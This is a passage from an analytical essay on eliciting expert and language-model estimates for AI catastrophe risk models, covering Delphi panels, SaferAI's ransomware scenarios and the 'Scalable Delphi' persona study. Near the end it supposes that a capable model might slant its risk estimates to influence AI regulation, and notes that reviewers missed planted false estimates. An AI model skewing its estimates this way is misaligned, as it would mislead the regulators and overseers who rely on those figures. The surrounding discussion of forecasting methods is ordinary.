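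In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and other people's written reasons. Saeri and colleagues do not appear to have published figures for how far the severity estimates moved between rounds, although their data are public. The later questionnaires contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but probably made people less likely to change them. We therefore can't tell how much of the final agreement came from the Delphi process.

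### Types of risk are not steps

The 24 domains cannot be linked in a chain. For example, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to build AI and release unsafe systems, would cause a catastrophe. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. A race could lead to dangerous systems, but the two numbers can't be multiplied as steps in a chain because each is already a probability of catastrophe. To build a chain, the organisers would have to ask one group how likely a race is to produce a dangerous system, and another how likely such a system is to cause a catastrophe.

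The domains also overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. The researchers note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the same few events accounted for the risk in every domain, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single domain. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall probability and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

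Another drawback of letting people choose their own domains is that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas, as the researchers acknowledge. People may study a danger because it worries them. All the experts, whatever their specialty, also chose the three domains that concerned them most, which hints at how a wider group might have answered. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this list but 20th in the severity ratings by people who said they knew about it.

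The non-specialists may have overestimated a danger they knew little about, or the severity scale may not have covered everything that concerned them. The two questions were too different to show which explanation is right. If a random sample of non-specialists had rated severity on the same scale, the study would have directly compared the two ways of assigning questions.

### Who can judge a technical step?

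Modellers have not simply recruited a panel for each step, partly because few people understand both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. This shortage came up at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues. SaferAI's researchers expect it to be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI. Modellers using a matched design for biological risk might therefore have to choose between biologists who know little about AI and a very small panel. Jackson and colleagues expect knowledge of how AI works in practice to spread, which would gradually make matching easier.

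The workshop also left open whether superforecasters could judge the technical steps instead. Results from forecasting tournaments on politics or AI benchmarks do not settle this, because the questions in those tournaments rarely require a detailed understanding of how an attack works. Jackson and colleagues' research priorities include using superforecasters instead of specialists or alongside them.

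Even with the right experts, someone would still have to estimate how the parameters are related. Most current models leave these relationships out, partly because estimating them is so much work. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. Each relationship needs its own estimate, often with less evidence than there is for the parameters themselves. Jackson and colleagues point out that the uncertainty this adds can defeat the purpose of modelling the relationships, which is a good argument for using fewer parameters.

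In SaferAI's model, the probability of each later step is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. But the model does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though its researchers expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. A matched design would be especially likely to miss this link, because one panel might study criminals' motives and another the technology.

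### Language models as panelists

Because specialists are scarce and expensive, some researchers have asked whether language models could replace them. SaferAI had human experts estimate the effect of AI in only one of its nine cyber scenarios and used experts simulated by language models for the other eight. One human expert then checked all the simulated values for implausible ones.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They gave one language model five personas, such as a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona made an estimate and explained it. The model, acting as a mediator, summarised the answers without naming the personas, and the personas then revised their estimates.

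The researchers first tested the panels on quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the results of other agents. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. Guessing the other agents' average success rate would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were using what they knew about the agents and not just spotting patterns in the numbers.

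These results are good, but predicting one agent's score from similar agents' scores is much easier than predicting what criminals would do with an AI system that does not exist. The panels also answered in a single round, so the test did not measure whether the Delphi discussion helped. The ranges that the personas considered plausible contained the correct answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark and model.

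Lorenz and Fritz then compared the models with human panels. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that attackers would complete one technical task with the help of AI. The panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. This mainly shows how unreliable a single panel of specialists can be. If a matched study had used only one of these panels, the choice of panel would have changed the estimates more than replacing the first panel with either model.

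On the ransomware scenario, the models' answers were close to the human medians for most probabilities but further from them for quantities such as the number of attackers. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study, so this comparison was not entirely independent. On a third set of questions, about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both models' estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median.

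### Five personas, one model

The harder problem is whether five personas amount to a panel. Lorenz and Fritz compared two kinds of difference in the ransomware estimates.

| | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Changing the model mattered about twice as much as changing the persona before the feedback and about nine times as much afterward, when the personas had nearly reached a consensus. Human experts can converge because one of them knows something the others don't. The five personas had little to learn from each other because they all came from the same model and had the same knowledge from the start.

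If the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five of them would be equivalent to only 1.1 independent experts, according to the formula for correlated errors in an earlier section. Lorenz and Fritz did not measure this correlation, but they advise against using the final spread of answers as a measure of uncertainty. The spread in the first round and the disagreement between different models are better measures.

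In another test, they replaced the five specialist personas with five identical superforecasters. The average estimates changed by only 3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, so the specialist personas had little effect. A design that assigned one step to a simulated biologist and the next to a simulated security specialist would therefore be matched in name only, because the same model would answer both. If that model tended to overestimate what AI can do, it would probably do so at every step, and the errors would compound.

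Using models from different companies should help, but they can still make the same mistake. One question in the ransomware scenario was about the amount paid when a victim pays. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. In both the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels, four of the five personas misread the condition and started from the average over all victims, which is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

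Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question to state the condition explicitly and asked the models again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Opus 4.1's estimates also started close to the human ones, but its estimate for the most capable AI system was 1.7 times as high.

The episode also suggests using simulated panels to test draft questions. Organisers could run a question past several models before any specialist sees it, and reword it if the models misread it or disagree about what the condition means. This would cost little, and the models would not need to forecast accurately. But agreement between them would not prove that a question was clear, since in this case they agreed on the wrong reading.

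Simulated panels would also weaken the practical argument for matching experts to steps. Human specialists have little time, which is a good reason to ask each of them about only one step. A language model can answer questions about every step hundreds of times, so an all-steps design takes little more effort than a matched one. The organisers could treat each company's model as a separate panel and see which steps the models' answers differ on.

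### Does success at forecasting settle the matter?

AI systems have become strong general forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares people and AI systems on questions about future events. The AIA Forecaster's developers reported in 2025 that it had matched superforecasters there, and more reports of parity followed in 2026. However, the AIA Forecaster did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets.

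Even if AI systems reached parity on ForecastBench, this would not show that they can replace specialists in forecasting AI risk. Jackson and colleagues note that such benchmarks have not yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Lorenz and Fritz add that forecasting an event differs from estimating a quantity, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker defeats a certain kind of defence. An event eventually happens or does not, but a single successful attack is compatible with many values of that chance. Another reason for caution is that accuracy on the short-run questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was almost unrelated to people's forecasts for 2100.

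The same objections apply to human superforecasters. If an organiser lets generalists answer a step because of their record on short-run questions, it is hard to see why these objections alone should rule out an AI system with an equally good record.

A stronger objection applies only to AI. Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are built much like the systems whose dangers they are estimating. A model that misjudges its own abilities might misjudge those of similar models too. A more capable model might also bias its answers because they will affect how people regulate AI. Comparing it with other models would not reveal this bias if they all shared it.

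Human reviewers serving as a safeguard would need to look for small errors that all point the same way, as well as implausible numbers. In SaferAI's test, a reviewer who had been warned about false estimates still described an increase from 70% to 90% as only "a little high".
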